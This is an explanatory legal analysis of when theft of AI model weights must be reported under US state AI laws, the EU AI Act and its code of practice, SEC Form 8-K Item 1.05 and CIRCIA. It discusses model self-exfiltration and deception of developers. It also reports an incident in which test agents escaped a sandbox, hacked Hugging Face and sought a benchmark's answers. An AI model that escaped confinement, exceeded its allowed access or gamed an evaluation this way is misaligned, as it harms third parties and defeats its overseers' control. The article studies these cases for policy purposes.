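# When the theft of AI model weights must also be reported under general cyber incident laws

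## How AI laws make weight theft reportable, and what they leave out

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer's computers adjust these numbers until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it can use the model without its developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of three US state laws on the most capable AI models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

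Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control. The thief can be an outsider who breaks in, an employee, or the model itself, if it has enough access to the machines it runs on to send its own files elsewhere. The theft can be hard to notice because the developer still has the original. It is also permanent, because a thief can easily duplicate the files and pass them on, and neither the developer nor a court can check that the last copy is gone. Most of the controls that limit misuse of a commercial model (account checks, filters on dangerous requests, logs, the power to cut a customer off) run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy does keep the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful tasks, but whoever holds the weights can often remove it with further training.

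People sometimes also use "model theft" for two acts that don't involve copying the weights, which are what AI laws single out. The first is unauthorised use, where someone with a stolen password or access key sends requests to a model that still runs on the developer's servers. The developer can end this by cancelling the key. The second is distillation, where someone collects a large number of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The imitator ends up with new weights that approximate the original's behaviour, and may have been a paying customer the whole time.

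Every reporting duty has four parts: who must report, what facts must be present before the duty applies (its trigger), how much time it allows and when that time starts (its clock), and who receives the report. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have AI-specific duties, which legislators wrote for AI models. General cyber duties cover security incidents at many kinds of company.

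### Three states, one definition

California's law, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated a replacement text with lawmakers, which became law on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo outside audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Therefore, in early December 2026, a theft can trigger a reporting duty under only California's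 law among the three.

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which they define as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Frontier developers must report regardless of revenue, but the laws' penalty clauses let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for a missed report only from a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

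The trigger is a "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition practically word for word. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
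- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Whether a weight theft is reportable usually depends on the injury condition. Suppose that an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and, as far as anyone knows, has not yet used them. Nobody has died or been injured, so no critical safety incident has occurred and no state reporting deadline starts to run. If somebody uses the stolen copy a year later to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the theft then qualifies. But the developer has to find out that its own model was used in the attack and that the attackers' copy came from the theft. It may well learn neither, because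 the thief runs the model on other machines, where the developer's logs don't record its use.

Financial loss does not count under the weights category, however large. The California bill's whistleblower chapter, in the state's Labor Code, has a broader definition that also lists weight theft resulting in damage to or loss of property, and it covers foundation models generally, not only those above the computing threshold. However, that definition identifies the employees whom the chapter protects, while the duty to report uses the narrower one.

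The other categories cover weight theft only in marginal cases. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a model, including its storage, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The model does none of these things when human hackers copy its weights.

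A model's escape may be reportable at once, even though a foreign spy's theft of the same files is not. A model that copied itself out would be evading its developer's control, and if it hid what it was doing, the deception category could apply even if nobody was injured. One could also argue that the weights of a leading model are worth more than $1 billion and count as lost property, since the laws include intangible property. However, the developer would still have its own copy, and the laws exclude falls in the value of a company's shares.

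The emergency rule does not close this gap either. Each law gives a developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, once it finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the rule applies only if there is already a critical safety incident, and a human's theft of weights becomes one only after it has caused an injury. This wording would not require a developer to warn anyone if it learned that thieves were preparing a first attack with its model, though other obligations might.

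The ordinary reporting deadlines for qualifying incidents differ by state. California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. A developer still investigating whether a stolen model caused an injury could therefore face the New York and Illinois deadlines well before it would concede that it had "discovered" an incident under California's law.

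California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York's go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. The reports contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, on the reporting forms, whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Lawmakers and governors will receive anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027 in California.

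New York nearly adopted a wider trigger. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used the term "safety incident", and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and, separately, unauthorised use of the model among the examples of such incidents. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the test. It did not have to cause injury. Theft of a dangerous model's weights could have met this test on the day it was discovered. The replacement text repealed the definition and adopted California's.

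### The European five-day rule

The EU's duty has two layers. Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) binds providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, puts the threshold at 10^25 operations for models deployed in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office exempts them. That is a tenth of the American figure, so the theft of a model between the two thresholds can fall under EU law but outside all three state laws. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

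The Act also does not mention stolen weights in its definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft might count as serious harm to property, but this is unsettled. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the definition for a separate reporting duty on high-risk AI systems and expressly does not address Article 55.

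The code of practice fills much of this gap. Providers can follow it voluntarily to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety and security chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that do not sign may prove compliance by other means. The same overview dates the underlying duties from 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

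Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for initial reports according to the severity of the incident. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five days start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report, and the breach need not injure anyone.

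However, the wording leaves some room to argue that theft by a human intruder isn't covered. The measure applies where "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, which fits a model that hacks a company or copies itself out better than one that an intruder takes from storage. The final report must also describe the model outputs that led to the incident, and a theft of files may involve no outputs. But the glossary supports covering human theft, because it defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights, or associated assets, from secure storage by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor". The drafters would have had no reason to add the unauthorised actor if they had only self-copying in mind.

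A signatory that wanted to delay reporting a theft could cite the Act's definition of "serious incident". The Act defines the term by a list of harms, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority. The signatory could argue that a theft causing none of those harms is not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline never applies. This is probably the weaker reading, because the measure gives exfiltration its own line and deadline, separate from those for death, health, property and infrastructure. That line would have very little effect if one of those harms had to occur first.

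After the initial report, the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The glossary counts an incident as resolved when the signatory has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks, so the updates can end even though nobody can recall stolen weights. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template with fields that follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

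| Rule | Whom it binds | When weight theft triggers a report | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same threshold, for models with a link to the state | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
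| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same threshold | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk (from 10^25 operations) | Only if the theft leads to a harm on the Act's list | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Signatories among those providers | Serious cybersecurity breach, including access to or transfer of weights by the model or an unauthorised actor; no injury condition | Five days from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |

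### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

The American condition that a theft must lead to injury is a poor test of what to report, because it depends on what the thief has done so far rather than what the thief now holds. Early notice is most useful between the theft and the first attack, when the authorities can still look for the copy or warn likely targets. There is a case for some limit, since "unauthorized access" alone would cover an engineer who opens a file without the right permission, and reports of every such lapse would overwhelm a small state office. A developer also needs its security staff to work on the breach in the first days, not on paperwork. But the EU's "serious" breach and New York's abandoned risk test both show that legislators can exclude trivial cases without requiring that someone be hurt first.

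Even before that point, all three state laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers that break their framework face a penalty, so a promise in it to notify the authorities of any theft would probably be enforceable, but none of the laws requires developers to make that promise. California and Illinois also encourage voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold, but only of critical safety incidents, so the same injury condition applies.

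The state definitions had their first prominent test in July 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems. The breach was not a weight theft, so it tested the deception category rather than the one for weights. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, during an internal test of offensive hacking ability. The researchers had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting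 a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face.

According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents did this to get the benchmark's answers. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Did OpenAI have to report this to a state? Arnold and Llerena think that it arguably did not. Three of the four categories require actual harm to people or damage on a vast scale, and the breach caused neither. That leaves deception, which they take element by element:

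- *Deceptive techniques against the developer.* The agents got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them and tried to pass its test with stolen information. Yet they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and the public account does not reveal whether they tried to hide their efforts.
- *Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* This is arguably met. An evaluation was under way, but its purpose was to measure hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment, and nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
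- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest to satisfy. Financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt, which puts the event a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Autonomous hacking ability does raise the potential consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in capability.

The last point is open to dispute. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk specifically lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. A state attorney general could argue that a successful real-world attack shows more risk than a good test score does. Still, every element must be present, and a company deciding whether to file could reasonably doubt two of them. The question was also partly hypothetical in July, since only California's law was in force.

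Arnold and Llerena object to the design more than to the outcome. Developers often can't tell whether a model deceived them, or whether an incident points to greater danger, until they have investigated. If a law requires a report only once this is known, developers must already have the information that the report should produce. Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reportable "even in the absence of harm". In response to concerns about the burden, they say that a wide range of incidents can trigger a report if the report is light, and that narrow triggers suit more onerous disclosures. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a bare notice first and the details later. The proposal is easier to apply to weight theft than to deception, because a developer that confirms an unauthorised copy left its systems does not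 have to work out what a model intended.

None of this is law in the United States yet. The three state acts preserve a developer's obligations under other laws, though each also provides a way for certain federal reporting rules to substitute for its own. A company that discovers its weights were copied but finds no victims may therefore have no duty to report the theft to California, yet still have to report it under a general cyber reporting duty because it has public shareholders, holds a federal contract or stored personal data on the same servers.

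## Telling investors: US securities disclosure

Companies whose shares trade on a US exchange must announce certain important events within days, on Form 8-K. The form has a numbered item for each kind of event, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a director. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 has required these companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote Item 1.05 for companies of every kind, and the item does not mention AI. It also applies whether or not anyone is injured, so a theft that falls outside California's law can still require a filing. The filing goes into a public database that shareholders, rival developers and the thief can read.

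### From theft to filing

The SEC (2023) defined a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of any information in them. Weight files are information in such a system, so copying them without authorisation jeopardises their confidentiality, whether the copying is done by a hacker, an employee or the model itself. An accident generally counts as an unauthorised occurrence too, so a developer that mistakenly left its weights in a publicly accessible folder could also have an incident.

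A series of related occurrences counts as one incident. Weight files are large, so a careful thief might send them out in small pieces over several weeks. The developer could not avoid disclosure by treating each piece as a separate, trivial leak.

Many commenters on the draft rule wanted the SEC to limit the definition to incidents that caused actual harm. The SEC refused, and one of its reasons closely fits weight theft. It wrote that after a theft of intellectual property, a company may suffer no immediate harm but foresee harm over time as other parties buy the information. The company can therefore find the theft material before the harm occurs.

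Only material incidents need a filing. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding whether to invest, or if it would have noticeably changed what courts call the "total mix" of information available to investors. The SEC kept this ordinary securities law test instead of writing a special one for cybersecurity. It also declined to set a dollar threshold, because a company can't always put a figure on damage to its reputation. In doubtful cases, companies should lean towards disclosure. Courts also weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a US nonprofit. A modest chance that a competitor will use stolen weights could therefore be material if the resulting loss would be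 very large.

The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but changed the wording after commenters warned that it would push companies to decide before they had enough information. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and revising internal procedures to extend the deadlines for assessing an incident.

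A company that knows enough to decide whether an incident is material cannot put off the decision because its investigation is unfinished. The SEC gave as examples an incident that affects a company's "crown jewels" and the exfiltration of large quantities of particularly important data. Theft of the weights of a developer's best model fits both descriptions. The developer may therefore have to decide on materiality soon after confirming that a copy was taken, even if it doesn't yet know who took it or how.

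The company then has four business days to file, counted from the day it decides the incident is material rather than the day it discovers it. A developer that decides this on Monday 7 December 2026 must file by Friday 11 December. If it decides on that Friday, it has until Thursday 17 December. The rule sets no maximum number of days between discovery and filing, and the SEC expects that most companies will not be able to determine materiality on the day they discover an incident. A company may warn the government or other companies in the meantime. Doing so does not in itself count as deciding that the incident is material, so an early report to the EU's AI Office would not start the four days.

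The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely material impact. The SEC dropped a proposal to require companies to disclose whether the incident was continuing, whether it had compromised data and whether the company had fixed the problem. Companies can also leave out technical details if disclosing them would impede their response. A developer could therefore leave out the flaw that let the thief in, and perhaps which model the thief took. It could hardly leave out the copying of weights if that made the incident material.

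If some of the required information is missing, the company must say so in the first filing and amend it within four business days of obtaining the information. It does not have to report every later development, but it may have a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when made, or to update one on which investors still rely. For example, a developer that reported the theft of only an old model would probably have to correct that statement if it then found that the thief had also copied the model's successor.

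The SEC softened the consequences of missing the deadline because Item 1.05 requires a quick judgement. A company that files late does not lose its right to use a simplified form for selling new shares, and a limited safe harbour protects it from some fraud claims over the failure to file. These protections do not cover a company that files a misleading account.

### When the Attorney General can hold back a filing

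A company may postpone the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days, but only for national security. After those 120 days, the SEC can grant more time by order. Other agencies can ask the Attorney General to act but can't authorise a delay. Requesting a delay does not suspend the filing deadline, so a developer that expects to need one has good reason to contact the Justice Department before it finishes assessing materiality.

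The test concerns the risk from *disclosure*, not the risk from the theft. A stolen model that is good at hacking endangers the public whether or not shareholders know about it, so the Attorney General would need a reason to think that an announcement would make matters worse. For example, investigators might be watching the server where the thief stored the copy, and the news could prompt the thief to move it. Or other developers might use the same vulnerable software and need time to fix it.

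F5, a US company whose products manage network traffic, obtained such a delay in a case that resembles weight theft. In its Form 8-K of 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed hacker had copied parts of the source code of its main product, BIG-IP, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. F5 had discovered the intrusion on 9 August, and the Justice Department determined on 12 September that a delay was warranted. Investors learned of the theft 67 days after F5 discovered the intrusion. A foreign government's theft of a frontier model could lead to a similar delay, so investors in an AI developer can't infer from a lack of disclosure that no theft has occurred.

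### Weights on somebody else's computers

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's amended share prospectus. A thief may therefore copy a developer's weights from a machine the developer does not own.

Item 1.05 covers machines that a developer uses but a cloud host owns, because the SEC's definition of information systems includes electronic resources that a company owns or uses. Many commenters wanted to narrow this to systems that the company owns, operates or controls. The SEC replied that a company could then evade the rule by contracting out all its information technology. It also doubted that a reasonable investor would dismiss a significant breach merely because the data sat on a cloud service. However, a developer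 generally doesn't have to make inquiries outside its regular channels of communication with the host, so how soon it learns of a breach at the host may depend on what its contract requires the host to tell it.

If the cloud host is a listed company, it has to assess for itself whether it must file. The SEC expects that, depending on the circumstances, the host, the customer, both or neither may have to file. If the thief logged in with a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the host might have little to disclose. But if the thief exploited a weakness in the host's infrastructure, other customers would reasonably wonder whether their data was safe. That doubt could matter more to the host's shareholders than the loss of one customer's model.

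Listed companies also own large stakes in AI developers. Strauss and colleagues give the examples of Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, and warn that trouble at the developer can spread to the investor. But owning shares in a developer does not make the developer's computers part of the investor's information systems. If someone stole OpenAI's weights from machines that Microsoft neither owned nor used, Microsoft would not have to file under Item 1.05, though it would still need to consider whether the theft was important enough to mention in its next quarterly report. If it had to write down its stake by a material amount, a separate item of Form 8-K could apply. But if the weights were on Microsoft's own cloud, or Microsoft kept a copy to run in its products, the theft would be an incident on Microsoft's systems.

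### Which developers have to file

Anthropic became subject to Item 1.05 in November 2026. On 26 October, it had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq two days later. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised a record $81.3 billion, and its share price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion.

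Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, went public in June. Foreign companies that report to the SEC as "foreign private issuers" have a lighter duty. They must use a different form, 6-K, to report material incidents that they have already disclosed abroad, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders.

OpenAI is not listed. In June, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company had filed a confidential draft registration statement, its first formal step towards a share sale. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to go public in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately. A confidential draft does not trigger the duty to file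 Form 8-K, which starts only once a registration statement takes effect. Until then, OpenAI would not have to publicly disclose a theft of its weights under Item 1.05, however serious the theft.

OpenAI would still have some obligations to the people buying its shares. Strauss and colleagues note that private companies are exempt from continuing disclosure but remain subject to the SEC's anti-fraud rules. Silence alone is usually not fraud, but a company can't tell prospective investors that its models are secure when it knows someone has stolen them. Large investors usually demand contractual assurances about such matters before they invest. The same rules would restrict executives who knew of the theft from selling their shares to buyers who did not.

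A company preparing to go public must also describe its main risks in its prospectus. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among the China-related risks in Anthropic's S-1. A company that has suffered a material theft can mislead investors by still describing such thefts as hypothetical.

### How much the theft would matter to shareholders

The SEC's examples of possible material impacts include harm to a company's competitiveness, reputation and customer relationships, and the possibility of litigation or investigations by US or foreign authorities. For a company like Anthropic, competitiveness is probably the most important of these. Its revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this weak by the company's standards and connects it with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI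 and others. If sales depend this much on having a better model than rivals, a competitor that obtained the same model for nothing could do serious damage.

This damage has limits. A thief could not openly sell access to the model in the United States or Europe without risking lawsuits, and running it for millions of customers would take a lot of hardware. An intelligence agency might keep its copy secret and never compete. Frontier models also lose their lead quickly, so a particular set of weights may not stay commercially valuable for long.

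But whoever obtains the stolen model could use it to build a better one. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to develop more capable AI, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A competitor that acquired Anthropic's best research model would gain some of the same help. The resulting harm to Anthropic could continue after the stolen model had lost its commercial value.

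Retraining a model can be very expensive, but a theft does not force the developer to do it, because the developer still has the original and can keep selling access to it. The developer might still choose to retrain, because a thief with the weights can study the model's defences much more closely than an ordinary customer can, and may find prompts that also defeat the safeguards on the official version. The developer would then have to improve those safeguards or withdraw the model early. It would also have to retrain, or restore a clean copy, if it suspected that the intruder had altered the weights as well as copied them.

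The direct legal penalties would be small for a developer of this size. The maximum penalty for a violation of California's law is $1 million, while Rijo puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Lawsuits, new government restrictions or the loss of customers who no longer trusted the company with their data could cost more than either penalty.

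Whether a theft is material depends partly on the company's size. Accountants sometimes use 5% of a financial figure as a first guide to materiality, although the SEC's staff warns against relying on it alone. For Anthropic, 5% of third-quarter revenue is $850 million. For a company with quarterly revenue of $100 billion, it is $5 billion. A theft that cost $1 billion in sales would exceed this threshold at Anthropic but fall far below it at the larger company.

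Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Microsoft earns most of its from software and cloud services, so they could lose exclusive control of a model and keep almost all of their customers. In March 2023, before Item 1.05 existed, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, a few days after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Four months later, Meta itself released the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for most people to download, so it evidently did not consider secrecy essential to its business at the time.

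Still, a large parent company can't assume that a theft is immaterial. Google's models support its search and cloud businesses, and investors have accepted enormous spending on data centres partly because they expect AI to pay for it. If a theft revealed poor security at a cloud company, that revelation could harm the company far more than the loss of the files. The SEC wrote that the same incident may be reportable for some of the companies it affects and not for others, or may become reportable at different times.

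Anthropic would probably have to disclose the theft of its best model, especially one it had not yet released, but probably not the theft of a retired model that customers no longer used. Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta might or might not have to disclose the theft of even a leading model. How dangerous the model is matters only if the danger affects the company's finances, reputation or legal position. The theft of a model that could help someone attack a power grid may therefore matter little to the shareholders of a very large company.

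### What companies have filed

Microsoft was one of the first companies to file under Item 1.05, which is meant for material incidents, but it filed before deciding that its incident was material. In January 2024, it disclosed that a Russian state-backed group had broken into corporate email accounts, including those of senior executives. It reported no material impact on its operations and had not yet determined whether a material effect on its finances was likely. In March, it amended the filing to add that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code repositories.

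Other companies did the same, and in May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked them to keep voluntary disclosures separate from required ones. He encouraged companies to use Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures, for incidents that were immaterial or that they had not finished assessing. A company that later finds the incident material must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision. An AI developer could use Item 8.01 to announce a theft quickly while it works out the consequences, but an investor who searches only for Item 1.05 filings could miss the announcement.

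No company appears to have used either item to report stolen model weights. F5's filing is the most useful precedent because it concerned secret technical files whose theft had not disrupted the company's operations. In October 2024, the SEC fined the email security company Mimecast $990,000, finding that it had played down a breach by not disclosing what kind of source code the hackers had taken. A developer that described the theft of its flagship model's weights only as the loss of "certain technical files" would run a similar risk.

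AI companies and their customers make securities filings about AI, but these seldom cover its dangers. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing agreements, purchases of computing power and financial results.

### The banks' petition against Item 1.05

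In May 2025, the American Bankers Association, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and three other banking associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule. Their petition covers both Item 1.05 and the corresponding Form 6-K requirements for foreign companies, according to the SEC's docket page, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. The associations wrote to the SEC again in April 2026, and consumer groups replied.

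The petition's main complaint is that companies must publicise attacks while they are still dealing with them. The associations argue that this interferes with law enforcement and with confidential reporting to other agencies, that the Attorney General's delay is too narrow and cumbersome to help, and that the mixture of Item 1.05 and Item 8.01 filings confuses investors. They also argue that criminals use the rule to pressure their victims. In November 2023, for example, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, had failed to disclose the attack, although the rule did not yet apply. A thief who held a developer's weights for ransom could threaten to do the same.

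The SEC had considered many of these objections before it adopted the rule. It accepted that an announcement might tip off an attacker, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk, particularly after it had dropped the requirement to disclose the more revealing details. It also pointed to evidence that late disclosure leads investors to misprice shares, which lets employees and even attackers profit by trading before the news is out. On confidential reporting, it answered that CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, helps the government respond to attacks but does not inform investors.

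Strauss and colleagues side with the SEC. They write that companies adapted easily to the new requirements and now disclose incidents in a more timely and comparable way. But disclosure could still have made some attacks harder to contain, which is the associations' main concern.

The petition is also less persuasive for AI developers than for banks. Banks already have to notify their federal regulators confidentially of serious incidents, so the government would still hear about an attack if Item 1.05 disappeared. The state AI laws require no such notice of a weight theft that has injured nobody. Without Item 1.05, a listed developer would still have to avoid misleading its shareholders and include material information in its regular reports, but investors might not learn of a theft for months.

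The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05, but it is reviewing Regulation S-K, which governs most of the non-financial information in company reports. That regulation contains the definitions behind Item 1.05 and requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, so the review could affect the rule even if the SEC rejects the petition. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that the agency has already proposed reducing disclosure about executive pay to lower companies' costs. However, Strauss and colleagues quote the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, in favour of basing disclosure on materiality, which Item 1.05 already does.

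### A separate item for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues want to extend the SEC's approach to cybersecurity disclosure to AI. They propose a new item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents and a standing section on AI in companies' annual reports, with SEC guidance on what counts as material. Their examples of AI incidents are systematic model failures, major service outages, errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers, and loss of access to an essential model supplied by another company. They prefer a materiality test to technical thresholds, such as the computing power used in training, because investors and courts already understand effects on a company's business.

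Stolen weights are not among the examples, and a new item would add little to the duty to report them. Weight theft is already a cybersecurity incident, and the new item, like the existing one, would apply only if the theft was material. The guidance could be more useful. For instance, the SEC could state that a company whose revenue depends on a proprietary model should normally treat the theft of that model's weights as material. It would then be harder for a developer to argue that the theft is unimportant because the developer still has the original weights.

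The brief's other proposal would bring more companies under Item 1.05. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to start reporting to the public even if its shares were unlisted. The JOBS Act raised this threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy or high-earning "accredited" investors. It also stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse these changes so that the largest private AI companies can't avoid disclosure. They had Anthropic and OpenAI in mind. Anthropic has since chosen to go public, but the change could still bring OpenAI under Item 1.05 if its share sale is delayed again.

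## Reporting to US agencies: CIRCIA and contractor rules

A developer with no public shareholders may still have to tell the federal government that someone has stolen its weights. The broadest such duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps companies and other agencies defend their networks. Unlike Item 1.05 filings, which are public, these reports will be confidential. The duty does not apply yet because CISA has not published the final rule to implement it. Until then, apart from securities law, the federal duties most likely to cover weight theft are those that developers accept when they sell to the government.

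### What Congress fixed and what CISA decides

Before CIRCIA, the government relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to the attacks on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network-management software to get into the organisations that installed them. The Colonial Pipeline attack led the company to shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the East Coast's fuel.

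The statute requires a covered entity to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It also limits the duty to organisations in 16 "critical infrastructure sectors" and sets a minimum level of severity for incidents, which CISA can raise but not lower. As DLA Piper (2024) points out, Congress left many of the other details to CISA, including which organisations in the 16 sectors must report, which incidents are serious enough, and what a report must contain.

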